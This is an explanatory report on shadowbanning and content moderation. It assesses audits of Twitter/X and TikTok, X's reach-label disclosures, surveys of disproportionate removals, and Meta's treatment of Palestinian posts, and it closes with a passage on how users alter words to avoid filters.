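Few creators can make 35 pairs of near-identical videos, so it makes sense for them to share results. Users test one another's suspicions about shadowbanning and report back, which University of Michigan researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation". The term comes from their 2024 study *"What are you doing, TikTok?"*, which used surveys and interviews with social media users of different races, genders and sexual orientations (University of Michigan School of Information, *Shadowbanning*, 2024).

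The participants reported frustration, lower engagement and possible loss of income. Some believed platforms were deliberately suppressing marginalised people, and some changed how they posted to avoid suppression. In the study, Delmonaco and colleagues describe the testing as something users do together, both to develop a theory and to check it.

The study is good evidence of how people reason about shadowbanning and how suspecting it harms them. It can't confirm that a platform demoted any of their posts, because it relies on what participants reported. It also focuses on marginalised users, so it can't show whether other people have the same experience as often.

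Pooling users' reports doesn't remove the bias in who reports. If 10,000 creators use a word that has no effect on reach, and 5% of them happen to lose views one week, a group that invites stories of lost views could collect 500 honest ones. The group could avoid this by deciding in advance who will post what, then counting every result, including those that show no drop.

### Searching for hidden accounts at scale

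Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, automated the kind of check that users make from a second account. In April 2020 they ran it on more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles. They counted an account as shadowbanned if Twitter left it out of suggestions, omitted it from search results even under its exact username, or replaced its posts with a notice saying the tweet was unavailable.

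Researchers started from four sets of accounts and used a program to check the profiles those accounts had interacted with, working outwards. They found restrictions on 2.34% of profiles around randomly chosen accounts, 1.97% around suspected bots, 0.74% around celebrities and 0.50% around members of the French parliament. The random set included only accounts created before late 2015.

Twitter had blamed bugs for some restrictions. Le Merrer and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation, in which a bug restricts each account with the same 2.34% probability. At that rate, about 16 accounts in one network of 703 would be restricted, but the program found about 319, too many to plausibly attribute to chance.

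Clustering among shadowbanned accounts rules out a bug that affects accounts uniformly at random, but not one that affects accounts with something in common. An ordinary spam rule could also produce clusters, because spam accounts often interact with one another. Ibrahim and Girmay report that in 2023 Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes repeatedly tested about 25,000 US accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and concentrated among bot-like accounts.

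When this method flags an account, Twitter was almost certainly restricting its visibility at that moment. But the method can't detect when Twitter ranks posts lower in people's feeds while still showing them in search, so its counts are minimums.

### An audit of views per follower

Twitter began showing view counts in 2022, which made it possible to look for demotion in feeds. In *Revealing The Secret Power*, Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024) used these counts to examine two sets of tweets, one on military aid to Ukraine between November 2022 and March 1, 2023, and the other on the 2024 US election. Without replies, retweets and quotes, the first set had 1.8 million tweets and the second had 7.2 million.

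Popular accounts get more views, so they divided each tweet's views by its author's followers:

p-score = views ÷ followers

If an account has 10,000 followers and a tweet gets 2,000 views, the p-score is 0.2. Galeazzi and colleagues compared the median scores for tweets with different kinds of links.

| Type of tweet | Ukraine | US election |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 0.246 | 0.056 |
| Link to another social platform | 0.150 | 0.024 |
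| Link to another tweet | 0.097 | 0.029 |
| Link to an unclassified website | 0.036 | 0.014 |
| Link to a news outlet | 0.033 | 0.012 |

For an account with 10,000 followers, the Ukraine medians correspond to 2,460 views for a tweet without a link and 330 for one with a link to a news outlet. The ratio was smaller in the election tweets, at a little under five to one.

Political views made much less difference. The median was 0.049 for ordinary users who supported Donald Trump and 0.048 for those who opposed him. It was 0.118 for supporters of military aid to Ukraine and 0.136 for opponents. Galeazzi and colleagues also found no systematic penalty for unreliable news sources or particular topics.

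Galeazzi and colleagues did find large gaps between some individual accounts. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had a median of 0.007 views per follower, against 0.084 for the Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news outlet with a similar number of followers. People who saw the two outlets' tweets shared them at similar rates, so the researchers consider the gap strong evidence that Twitter reduced RT's visibility. That is plausible, but RT was under EU sanctions at the time, and legal blocks in some countries would also lower its views per follower. Trump's median was about four times Kamala Harris's, but two presidential candidates differ in so many ways that the comparison is weak evidence about the algorithm.

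Galeazzi and colleagues attribute the gap for links to the algorithm because the gap appears whatever kind of site the link leads to, but they acknowledge that they can't establish the cause without access to the system. A link can take readers away before they like or reply, so a system that ranks by predicted engagement might place tweets with links lower even without a rule against them. Accounts that post many links may also be less interesting to their followers. One of the most active accounts posted 38 times a day, with links in 97.5% of its tweets. Comparing tweets with and without links from the same account would help separate the effect of links from differences between accounts.

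### How half a million observations can mislead

Ibrahim and Girmay's TikTok audit shows how easily this kind of data can produce a false result. They recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour from April 3 to 28, 2026, for a total of 556,946 observations. When they treated each observation as independent, the two sides of the Israel/Palestine topic differed in views per follower with a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the side made no difference) of about 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

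But a video's view count at 3 p.m. is almost the same as its count at 2 p.m., so the second observation adds little information. When Ibrahim and Girmay reduced the data to one value per account, they had 13 accounts in one group and 12 in the other, and the gap between the groups nearly vanished (p = 0.81).

They checked the two methods by randomly assigning accounts to political sides, which removes any real effect of politics. The method that pooled hourly observations still reported a significant difference 95% of the time. The account-level method did so about 4% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

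Dividing views by followers also made large accounts look suppressed, because views did not rise in proportion to followers. On videos about Trump, an account with ten times the followers got only about five times the views, and on Israel/Palestine videos the number of followers made almost no difference. The median pro-Palestinian account was 3.6 times as large as the median pro-Israeli one, and pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic.

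The audit can rule out only large gaps in how TikTok treats the two sides. An account from a favoured side could still beat one from the other side in up to about 75% of pairings without contradicting the data. Because the audit compares whole accounts, it also can't identify demotion of particular posts.

Some of this criticism applies to the Twitter audit, which compared individual tweets, many of them from the same accounts. Its very small p-values for links are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. The gap in the medians is still large, and it appears in two collections gathered by different methods. The audit's comparison of political views is less affected, because Galeazzi and colleagues averaged each account's tweets first.

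### Controlled accounts, experiments and leaks

Researchers can also create accounts, known as sock puppets, control what each one follows and watches, and record what the platform recommends to it. Ibrahim and other colleagues used this method in an earlier audit and reported that TikTok favoured Republican-aligned content during the 2024 US election. With sock puppets, researchers know who the audience is, but they see only what the platform recommends to invented users, who may not behave like real ones.

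Experiments inside a platform give stronger evidence. In 2022 Huszár and colleagues used an experiment in which Twitter had kept a random group of users off its ranked timeline. The random assignment let them attribute differences in exposure to the algorithm. They estimated that it amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries, Ibrahim and Girmay report. The same study found no significant link between an individual politician's party and amplification, so even with this design, the results for groups and individuals differed. Outsiders can't run such an experiment without the company's help.

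Leaked documents can show that a platform intended to suppress posts, which view counts can't. In March 2020 The Intercept published an internal document in which TikTok told moderators to suppress certain users' posts, according to Refinery29's *What Is Shadow Banning & Why Are TikTokers Complaining About It?* (2020). The document proves that TikTok had such a policy at some point, but it doesn't show how consistently moderators followed it or whether it explains any particular creator's lost views.

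### From denials to published labels

In 2020 Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said that shadowbanning was "not a thing". Whether that is true, as with other platforms' denials, depends largely on how shadowbanning is defined. X says it doesn't limit content because of a person's views or opinions. The Twitter audit found little difference between political camps, which is broadly consistent with X's claim.

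X, formerly Twitter, has disclosed more about restricted reach over time. Engadget's *Twitter starts putting labels on tweets with restricted reach* reported that the company began labelling some of these tweets in April 2023. The restrictions could mean excluding tweets from search and the main timelines. Twitter initially used the labels only for possible violations of its hateful conduct rule. In September 2023 an X designer previewed notices that would tell users when a label on their account might reduce their reach (Fortune, 2023).

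X also published part of its ranking code in 2023, but it withheld some elements and didn't keep the code up to date, according to Social Media Today. Some readers misread rules for Spaces, Twitter's live audio rooms, as evidence that the platform demoted ordinary tweets, according to a post quoted by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP).

On August 13, 2026, X released the code that affects visibility in its main feed and a tool called Under the Hood. The tool gives users a monthly report of labels on their account and posts that may limit their reach. X first offered it to a random group of accounts that were at least a year old, and users needed to have posted at least 10 times in the previous month.

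Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026) is an early report on the tool. X had labelled two of the blogger's 383 posts from July as possible spam and hidden them from recommendations to non-followers. The report didn't identify the two posts. The label's name includes "high recall", which indicates that X set a low threshold for applying it.

X has since filled some gaps. *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in September X began showing restrictions required by local laws, including the country where it withholds a post. On October 30 it began identifying individual posts, but only when fewer than 5% of an account's posts that month have the same label, according to *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (popculturenews, 2026).

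### What X's tool leaves unanswered

The 5% limit excludes many of the people with the most reason to check. Someone with a label on 40% of their posts gets a count of the labelled posts but no list of them. The limit also excludes anyone who has a labelled post and posts 20 times a month or less, because a single post is then at least 5% of the total. X may withhold the full list because it would help spammers learn what its filters miss.

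Even when the tool identifies a post as labelled, the user doesn't learn which word or image caused the label. In Roboin Blog's example, the report gives the label's general meaning and effect, but not how many views the post lost. A creator who wants to know whether X labelled a post because it contained the word "lesbian" would still have to compare labelled and unlabelled posts and guess.

A report without labels doesn't rule out low ranking either, because the ranking score also depends on predicted engagement and on discounts for repeated posts and for authors the viewer doesn't follow. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* describes a less obvious way a reply can be demoted without a label. When X's software classifies a reply as spam, it can set the reply's ranking score to zero and add a label. The published code exempts government accounts and accounts with a high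 internal reputation score from the label, but can still set their replies' scores to zero. The blogger who found this had not seen the tool's output and couldn't tell how often it happens. It would affect prominent accounts, so it doesn't explain small creators' complaints.

X also withheld the instructions it gives to some of its classifiers, explaining in a code comment that this makes the system harder to game. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* notes that X published a small version of its ranking model but not the larger one it uses. So outsiders can see how the parts fit together but can't rerun the system to find out why a particular post ranked where it did.

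### Are the avoided words penalised?

Many users write "unalive" instead of "kill", "die" or "suicide" because they expect a penalty for the ordinary words. Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill “unalive”*, acknowledges that the penalty may be only a perception and says nobody is willing to find out what happens to someone who uses the words. Dash objects to the habit but doesn't test whether the penalty exists.

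The audits described here don't test it either, because none changed one word in a post and measured the effect. Le Merrer and colleagues looked for hidden accounts, Ibrahim and Girmay compared political sides, and Galeazzi and colleagues compared links, topics and viewpoints. The closest evidence comes from the Ukraine tweets, where reports of the war and its events had the highest median views per follower of five topics, at 0.143. That result would be surprising if Twitter had heavily demoted every mention of killing in early 2023. But these tweets came from a search for military terms such as "missiles" and "tanks", and the result isn't evidence about mentions of suicide or about TikTok, where users are probably more afraid to use such words.

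A penalty for some uses of these words is plausible, since platforms restrict some posts about violence and self-harm, and a single word can raise a classifier's score. But this doesn't show that TikTok demotes every caption containing "suicide", because a classifier may respond quite differently to a news report, a joke and a description of a method. TikTok also blocks searches for some terms, but that doesn't show whether it demotes posts containing them.

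A direct test would use many accounts to post matched videos, with "kill" in one version and "unalive" in the other, and assign the versions at random. It would have to cover each platform separately and include more than one kind of post. On X, researchers could compare the number of labels as well as views. Ordinary creators would struggle to run such a test alone, partly because someone who has written "unalive" for years has no recent posts containing "kill" to compare.

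## Evidence of unequal suppression on real platforms

Platforms publish almost no figures comparing how often they penalise different groups of users. Outsiders have instead surveyed users, compared samples of real posts and collected complaints. Surveys and samples can be used to compare groups, but a collection of complaints usually includes complaints from only one group.

### Three groups that report more removals

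Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed 909 American adults for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021). They asked whether a social media site had taken down any of the person's content in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with", and asked the same about accounts. Overall, 29% reported losing content and 12% reported losing an account. The researchers recruited extra transgender people, conservatives and members of ethnic minorities, so these totals don't represent the US public.

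Among transgender participants, 46% had lost content and 19% had lost an account, compared with 26% and 10% of cisgender participants. Among conservatives, 34% had lost content and 21% had lost an account, compared with 25% and 10% of moderates. Sixteen percent of Black participants had lost an account, compared with 10% of white participants.

The table shows the gaps as odds ratios, adjusted for age, income, education and other characteristics. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 46% chance corresponds to odds of 0.85 (0.46 ÷ 0.54). An odds ratio of 2 means that one group's odds are twice the other's. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

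| Comparison | Content removed | Account removed |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender and non-transgender | 3.22 (2.06–5.07) | 4.01 (2.14–7.55) |
| Conservative and moderate | 1.77 (1.04–3.01) | 2.94 (1.48–5.94) |
| Black and white | 1.43 (0.99–2.06) | 2.51 (1.51–4.17) |

The excess for Black participants is clear for account removals but not for content removals. Haimson and colleagues found no significant excess among lesbian, gay and bisexual people who weren't transgender, or among people of colour who weren't Black. The result for conservatives is a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers recruited more of them partly because of the pattern in early results.

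In a second survey, Haimson and colleagues asked people who had lost posts or accounts to describe what happened. They analysed the answers of 207 people who were conservative, transgender or Black (some belonged to more than one group) and sorted the content by type. The table gives the share of each group who described each type.

| Removed content | Conservative (70) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
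|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| About Covid-19 | 19% | 6% | 2% |
| Adult and against the rules | 14% | 5% | 11% |
| Removed as adult but within the rules | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men | 1% | 15% | 7% |
| About racial justice or racism | 1% | 6% | 11% |

Facebook banned one conservative participant for 30 days after he wrote that he hated LGBT people. It removed a transgender participant's coming-out post within an hour. Tumblr removed a selfie of another transgender participant with tape covering their chest, although its rules allowed the picture.

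Conservative, transgender and Black users can all be right that they lose more, but a higher removal rate doesn't by itself show bias. Suppose two groups each publish 1,000 posts and have 40 removed. In group A, 100 posts break the rules and 30 of the removals are correct, so the platform wrongly removes 10 of 900 harmless posts, or 1.1%. In group B, only 20 posts break the rules and 10 of the removals are correct, so it wrongly removes 30 of 980 harmless posts, or 3.1%. Haimson and colleagues' descriptions suggest that conservatives are closer to group A, and transgender and Black users to group B. This would also fit Tech Policy Press' *What does research tell us about technology platform censorship?*, which found little evidence that platforms over-moderate conservatives.

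The survey can't show actual removal rates, because nobody counted the participants' posts. The removals are also self-reported, and people more inclined to dispute a removal will report more of them. About 23% of those who lost content blamed a user acting as a moderator or administrator rather than the platform.

The judgements about which posts broke the rules can also be disputed. Two of the researchers made them from participants' own descriptions, and all the authors disclosed that they are politically liberal. One participant had posted "Men are trash" about being sexually assaulted. The researchers placed the post in a grey area because, they argued, criticism of a dominant group differs from criticism of a marginalised one. Facebook's rules at the time also protected men, so the removal may have been correct under those rules, in which case the participant's complaint is about the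 rule itself.

Haimson and colleagues also report that in 2019 Facebook researchers studied a proposed system for automatically disabling Instagram accounts and found that it was 50% more likely to disable Black users' accounts than white users'. The researchers' superiors halted the work, and the company later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. Internal data like this doesn't rely on users' memories or self-reports. But the 50% figure includes any accounts that deserved to be disabled, so it doesn't measure a difference in false positive rates.

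### Posts about experiencing racism

A fairer comparison would hold the type of post roughly constant. *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (Lee and colleagues, 2024) attempted this with real posts from a neighbourhood-based social media platform in which people described being the target of racism. *Won't you be my neighbor?* (Lee, 2023), an earlier dissertation on the same question, drew on millions of posts and used negative posts that weren't about race as the comparison. That choice matters because people describing a bad experience tend to use angry words, and an angry post about a parking dispute could also trigger a filter.

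Lee and colleagues ran the posts through five widely used moderation algorithms from major online platforms, including recent large language models. The algorithms disproportionately flagged the accounts of racism as toxic, as the laboratory tests would suggest. The study goes further than those tests because it used posts people had written for their neighbours, not examples researchers had composed to be difficult. But like the tests, it measures what the algorithms would flag, not what a platform would remove.

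Human users also flagged posts describing racism disproportionately. A platform therefore couldn't close the gap just by replacing its software with people, and it might reproduce the gap if it trained software on their reports. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw someone else's post about racism suppressed thought worse of the community and of their own place in it.

Lee and colleagues then reworded the guidelines, which reduced people's tendency to silence such posts across the political spectrum. Some of the flagging must therefore have depended on what people thought the rules were for, because new wording would not have changed a fixed hostility to the subject. Rewording is an encouraging and cheap remedy for biased user reports, but it wouldn't change the score that an existing classifier gives the same post, and the experimental effect may fade once people have seen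 the guidelines many times.

### Palestinian and Arabic-language posts

The best evidence about Palestinian content comes from a review of its own conduct that Meta commissioned from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy, after fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022) drew on internal data that other researchers couldn't see. It found that Meta had wrongly enforced its rules more per user against Arabic content than against Hebrew content, and had been more likely to miss violations in Hebrew.

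This was partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none that worked in Hebrew. The Press Council's *Unprecedented surge in hate speech against Palestinians on digital platforms* also describes this gap. Meta also didn't always send Arabic posts to reviewers who knew the dialect. In one case, a worker at an outsourcing company blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, after confusing it with an armed group on a US sanctions list.

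BSR called the bias unintentional and found no evidence that Meta meant to discriminate. Its per-user comparison adjusts for the size of the two populations, but Arabic speakers could still have posted more per person, or about riskier subjects. BSR didn't publish the rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap was.

Meta's policy on Dangerous Organisations and Individuals is the most important rule in this case. It bans designated organisations from Meta's platforms and restricts posts that praise or support them. Hamas is one of these organisations, and a journalist can hardly cover Gaza without mentioning it. The policy makes exceptions for news reporting, but a filter or a hurried reviewer has to distinguish a report of what Hamas did from approval of it.

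Meta also treated the Arabic word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr", as praise whenever someone used it about a person on its list. Palestinians also use the word in mourning, including for civilians. In March 2024 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, found this treatment too broad. In July Meta agreed to allow the word unless the post otherwise praised violence or broke a rule.

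After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 and the start of Israel's war in Gaza, Meta lowered the threshold at which its software would stop recommending a post that might break the rules. That made false positives more likely in Arabic, where BSR had already found too many. Meta also expanded its Arabic and Hebrew review teams at the same time, which would have made false positives less likely.

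For *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), Human Rights Watch asked the public for examples of suppressed posts about Israel and Palestine from any viewpoint, and reviewed 1,050 cases from October and November 2023. It judged that 1,049 involved peaceful content supporting Palestine and one involved content supporting Israel. The ratio depends heavily on who heard the request and trusted Human Rights Watch enough to answer, as the organisation acknowledged.

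The largest collection of cases is in *The Platformicide of Palestine* (Cristiano, 2026), which the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh published in June 2026. Fabio Cristiano, a researcher at Utrecht University, led an analysis of 3,520 cases that users submitted to 7amleh between January 2021 and December 2025, split almost equally between Facebook and Instagram. Account suspensions made up 33.7% of the cases, other account restrictions 29.5% and removed posts 25%.

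Cristiano's team could identify the policy behind Meta's decision in only 1,144 cases, where Meta had named it or the team could infer it from the content. The policy on dangerous organisations accounted for 654 of these (57%), and for 71% of those involving journalists. Nobody knows which rule Meta applied to the other 2,376 users, so they may still have broken one. Screenshots showed both the penalty and the penalised content in 620 cases, so an outside reader couldn't check whether Meta had been wrong in most of the collection.

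The restorations are more informative because Meta reversed its own decisions. It did so in 926 cases, or 26% of the collection, after 7amleh intervened, and gave a clear explanation in fewer than a third of them. TikTok reinstates about 3% of the videos it removes, but the difference doesn't show that Meta makes more errors, because TikTok's figure covers all its removals, while 7amleh passed on cases that someone already believed were mistaken.

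Changes over time are harder to interpret. Cristiano reports that Meta admitted 14 wrongful removals before October 7, 2023 and 248 afterwards. Meta may have made far more mistakes during the war, as Cristiano concludes, or it may have become more willing to admit them to an organisation it deals with regularly. Cristiano also reports that restorations rose from 2.2% to 44.2%, but the counts behind those percentages are 17 and 330, which add up to much less than 926. The effect of the change to the "shaheed" rule is also uncertain, because the word appeared in only 17 of the 3,520 cases.

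Meta has not accepted that any of this amounts to systematic censorship. It told Human Rights Watch that about a thousand examples, out of the enormous amount posted about the war, couldn't prove such a claim. According to The Express Tribune's *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026), Meta has also said it was working to make Arabic moderation more accurate, send posts to reviewers who know the dialect and explain its decisions more clearly. Meta's point about the thousand examples is statistically sound, but it would be more convincing if Meta, which has the full records, published how often such cases occur.

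7amleh campaigns for Palestinian users, and the report calls the pattern an "intentional erasure". The cases contain little evidence of anyone's intentions, but they do show that Meta repeatedly penalised posts and accounts that it later restored, and that it left almost half of 7amleh's 2,828 appeals unanswered.

### Testing the explanations

A biased classifier would flag harmless posts that the rules clearly allow. Lee and colleagues' results fit this well, as do the coming-out post and the Tumblr selfie. But one transgender participant in the 2021 survey lost videos of cats playing and napping because the platform misclassified them as sexual content, which looks more like an ordinary software error than a reaction to gender.

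Moderation rules can suppress some groups more than others even if every decision is accurate. In 2019 Facebook removed a post in which Carolyn Wysinger, a Black activist, responded to a racist post by calling white men "so fragile". Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) explains that Facebook banned attacks based on any race or gender. Even perfect enforcement of that rule would remove posts that complain about racism in general terms, which Black users have more reason to write. Nudity rules raise a similar problem when they depend on whether a chest is male or female. *Transgender and nonbinary social media users experience disproportionate content removals* (Hindi, 2024) describes a case in which Instagram removed two transgender users' shirtless photographs, and on which the Oversight Board invited public comments in 2022.

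The two causes call for different remedies, and a platform could tell them apart by having skilled reviewers apply the written rules to a sample of removed posts. Removals that the reviewers overturn are errors by the classifier or the original moderator. If the removals they uphold still show a gap between groups, the rules are contributing to it or one group breaks them more often. A platform can also test a rule's effect by changing the rule. When Meta relaxed its treatment of "shaheed" in July 2024, it could have compared the change in removals of posts containing the word with the change in removals of similar Arabic posts without it.

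Coordinated false reporting is a different kind of cause because the hostility comes from other users. Many members of a group agree to report the same account, often for something serious such as impersonation or child safety. Even if the platform ignores the number of reports, they can harm the account by sending old posts to a reviewer or classifier that would not otherwise have checked them. Suppose each check of a harmless post has a 1% chance of a wrongful removal, regardless of who posted it. If attackers report 50 of a bar's harmless posts, the bar has about a 39% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Each removal may also add a strike to the account.

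Only 3 of the 207 people in the 2021 survey described being mass reported. Users normally can't see who reported them, so some victims wouldn't know, and other users may suspect a campaign where there was none. False reports can't explain many video removals on TikTok, because the company takes down nearly all of those videos before any user reports them. They could still matter for accounts and on other platforms. To detect a campaign, a platform could look for a burst of reports from accounts that have reported the same targets before. It should also expect some unequal reporting without coordination, since Lee and colleagues found that ordinary users disproportionately flag descriptions of racism.

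Instagram suspended accounts belonging to LGBTQ venues and groups between September and November 2026. The suspensions could reflect unequal treatment or general errors in AI moderation, since Meta's automated systems were also wrongly banning people with no connection to these groups that year. A list of suspended gay bars isn't enough to tell which. That requires comparing their suspension rate with the rate for bars of similar size that post similar photographs of drinks and dancing, over the same weeks. If Instagram suspended 3% of both, the cause was probably general. If it suspended 3% of the gay bars and 1% of the others, something about the gay bars' posts, or about the people reporting them, made a difference.

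A general failure can also widen an existing gap. If a faulty update doubles everyone's false positive rate, one group's rate might rise from 0.1% to 0.2% while another's rises from 0.2% to 0.4%. The ratio stays the same, but the second group gets twice as many additional errors for the same number of posts.

Deliberate suppression is the hardest explanation to establish from outcomes, because each of the others can produce the same pattern. Establishing it requires testimony or documents, such as TikTok's leaked instructions to moderators. Governments may also prompt deliberate suppression. *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (Biddle, 2026) reported from company records that Israel had urged Meta to take down posts supporting Iran. The request doesn't prove that Meta complied, or that it would have kept the posts otherwise. For a 2025 report, 7amleh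 collected testimony from 15 LinkedIn users and interviewed employees of LinkedIn and its owner, Microsoft. Employees had complained to senior managers about "double standards" over Palestine as early as October 2023, which shows concern inside the company but not how it treated posts.

In the halted research at Facebook, the company's own researchers found that a proposed system would disable more Black users' accounts. After that, the company could no longer claim not to know of the risk, though nobody has shown that it wanted this outcome.

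A broad rule and poor handling of Arabic explain most of what BSR and the later collections found about Palestinian content, without assuming a plan to silence Palestinians. There is direct evidence that biased algorithms and biased human reports both contribute to the suppression of posts about racism. There is much less evidence of coordinated reporting, largely because the platforms hold the reporting records.

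### Why collected cases cannot give a rate

Every collection of complaints lacks a denominator, the total number of posts or accounts from which the cases came. Cristiano's count of 926 restorations is a rough minimum for the number of wrongful decisions affecting people who contacted 7amleh. It doesn't show how many harmless posts Palestinians published on Facebook and Instagram over five years, or how many people lost a post and didn't complain.

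Suppose a platform wrongly removes 5,000 of group A's 10 million harmless posts and 2,000 of group B's 1 million. B's false positive rate is 0.2%, four times A's. If 1% of the people affected in each group complain, someone collecting complaints gets 50 cases from A and 20 from B, and A appears to have the bigger problem. If a well-known organisation encourages group B to report, and 10% do, the collector gets 200 cases from B, even though the platform's behaviour hasn't changed.

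Published counts of digital violations vary widely. 7amleh's *July–September 2026 Quarterly Report* documents 308 over three months, including hate speech as well as censorship. The Palestinian media network Raya (2026) reported 718 violations against Palestinian content in August alone. The collectors evidently used different definitions or received different complaints. Percentages within a single collection are also hard to interpret. Global Voices' *Digital erasure* (2025) reports that 31% of the cases the Palestinian group Sada Social recorded in 2024 came from Instagram and 12% from X. Instagram may treat Palestinians worse than X does, or it may have more Palestinian users.

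The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, ran a survey in 2025 on the removal of posts about abortion. It received close to 100 examples and judged that most hadn't broken the platforms' rules. Those examples can show that a platform removes lawful medical information and which rules it cites. But the group invited responses from people who had lost posts, so the survey can't show what share of abortion posts platforms remove, or whether they remove other health information less often.

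A platform could calculate the rate without reviewing every post:

false positive rate = removals × share of removals that were wrong ÷ harmless posts

A platform already knows how many posts it removed and how many it left up. To compare error rates between groups, it would need to draw a random sample of each group's removed posts, whether or not anyone had appealed, and have people who know the dialect judge them against the written rules without seeing the original decision. A few hundred removed posts per group would be enough to distinguish a 20% error rate among removals from a 40% one. A smaller random sample of the posts left up would show roughly how many of them were harmless. The platform would have to do the same for demotion, which complaints rarely capture.

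Researchers without access to the removal records would have to follow harmless posts and wait for the platform to remove some, which takes far more data. They would need about 23,500 harmless posts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2%. They would also have to know who belongs to each group, which is harder for race or sexuality than for language. Volunteers could tell researchers their identity and share their posting and enforcement records, as long as the researchers recruit them before anything is removed.

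## How users alter posts to avoid being flagged

A user who expects a filter to wrongly flag a post can abandon the post, publish it anyway or disguise the part that the software might recognise. Most disguises change only a word or two. Yates (2024) reports in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* that the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun calls this "linguistic self-censorship", in which the user censors a word but still gets the message out.

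### Changes to spelling, sound, words and images

The simplest way to disguise a word is to change its spelling. People in early online forums replaced letters with numbers and symbols, a habit called leetspeak. "Le$bean" and "qu33r" work the same way. Readers take the dollar sign for an S because of its shape.

Other disguises rely on sound. "Seggs" stands for "sex", and "cornucopia" stands for "homophobia" because the two words have the same rhythm and some of the same sounds. *Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) also records abbreviations that users have turned into words, such as "LeG BooTy" for LGBT.

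Users can also substitute a different word. According to WILL's *From cool to selfie to slay*, "unalive", meaning "kill" or "die by suicide", came from a 2013 Spider-Man meme and a 2018 meme about the game Roblox before people discussing mental health on TikTok adopted it. The use of "accountant" to mean a sex worker is older than TikTok. A list of flagged words can include "unalive" with little risk of confusion, but adding "accountant" would also flag posts about actual accountants.

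Emoji can combine these methods. The corn emoji stands for "porn" because the words rhyme. Pictures of white objects, such as a tooth or a roll of toilet paper, stand for "white" in posts about white people, and some users write "blank google doc" instead.

Video creators can disguise a word in the captions, the sound or the picture. Many say the word normally but alter it in the on-screen text, which they think the software checks more closely. Others whisper it or replace it with a gesture, such as a bent wrist for "gay". *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026), a study of TikTok posts, treats these combinations of text, sound and image as part of algospeak.

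An altered word can also become a joke and a sign of belonging while still disguising the original. TikTok's text-to-speech feature read "le$bean" aloud as "le dollar bean" in a lesbian couple's video, and other lesbian users began to call themselves "le dollar bean."

Other languages offer options that English lacks. Several Arabic letters, including those for b, t and th, have the same basic shape and differ only in their dots. During the fighting of May 2021, some Palestinians and their supporters wrote posts without the dots, much as scribes wrote the earliest Arabic manuscripts. A fluent reader can usually work out the words from context, but software trained on dotted text may not recognise them.

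Chinese has many words that sound alike but use different characters. Hughes and colleagues note that critics of President Xi Jinping have written the characters for "narrow-necked bottle" instead of his name, which sounds similar. These users are avoiding state censorship as well as a company's rules, and they can face a much worse penalty than a lost post if the wrong reader understands them.

### Who alters posts, and why

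For *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (2023), Klug, Yurechko and Ella Steen interviewed 19 TikTok creators about why they used algospeak. They found participants by searching TikTok for 70 well-known examples of algospeak and contacting people who had used them. The participants were 19 to 32 years old and had between 14,000 and 554,100 followers. Fifteen lived in the United States, two in Britain and two in Canada.

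Most creators had received at least one notice that they had broken TikTok's rules, for example on nudity, harassment or dangerous acts. All of them described the flagged content as harmless. They altered words to avoid another notice, basing their choices on the penalties they had already received. A creator who talked about books used an emoji in place of "murder" when discussing fictional killings, to avoid a violation for dangerous acts.

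Five participants also wanted to avoid shadowbanning, which they believed TikTok had done to them. Three others used altered words too but doubted that shadowbanning happened, and one of them said algospeak might be a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

The creators' explanations are better evidence of their motives than of what TikTok's software did. One creator said TikTok had shadowbanned a video about LGBTQ issues ten times and only showed it widely on the eleventh attempt, and that the video had needed a lot of algospeak. The altered words may have made the difference, but repeated uploads also gave the video more chances to find an audience.

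Every interview participant had used algospeak, so the interviews can't show what share of creators use it. Sixteen of the 19 participants were white, so there is little evidence about how reasons for using it differ by race.

In *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (2023), Calhoun and Fawcett found that users most often altered words about race, gender and sex. A large portion of their examples came from Black, transgender and queer creators on TikTok. Calhoun told Yates that people from all backgrounds altered words, but that those who expressed the most fear of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups.

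Calhoun and Fawcett also found altered words in posts that ran little risk of removal. Some users wanted to be funny or inventive, and others wanted to show which side they were on. A user who writes "Israhell", for example, alters Israel's name and also expresses an opinion of the country. Users can carry the habit even to platforms where they have nothing to evade, such as Tumblr, which Hughes and colleagues say does not monitor text.

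*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* reports a survey of 627 people in the UK who had posted on TikTok. After weighting to correct for the extra LGBTQ people the researchers had recruited, 12.8% reported that TikTok had removed something they posted, and 14.1% believed it had suppressed something. The table gives the rates by ethnic group, with the number of respondents in brackets.

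| Ethnic group | Reported a removal | Believed a post was suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| White (511) | 12.3% | 12.5% |
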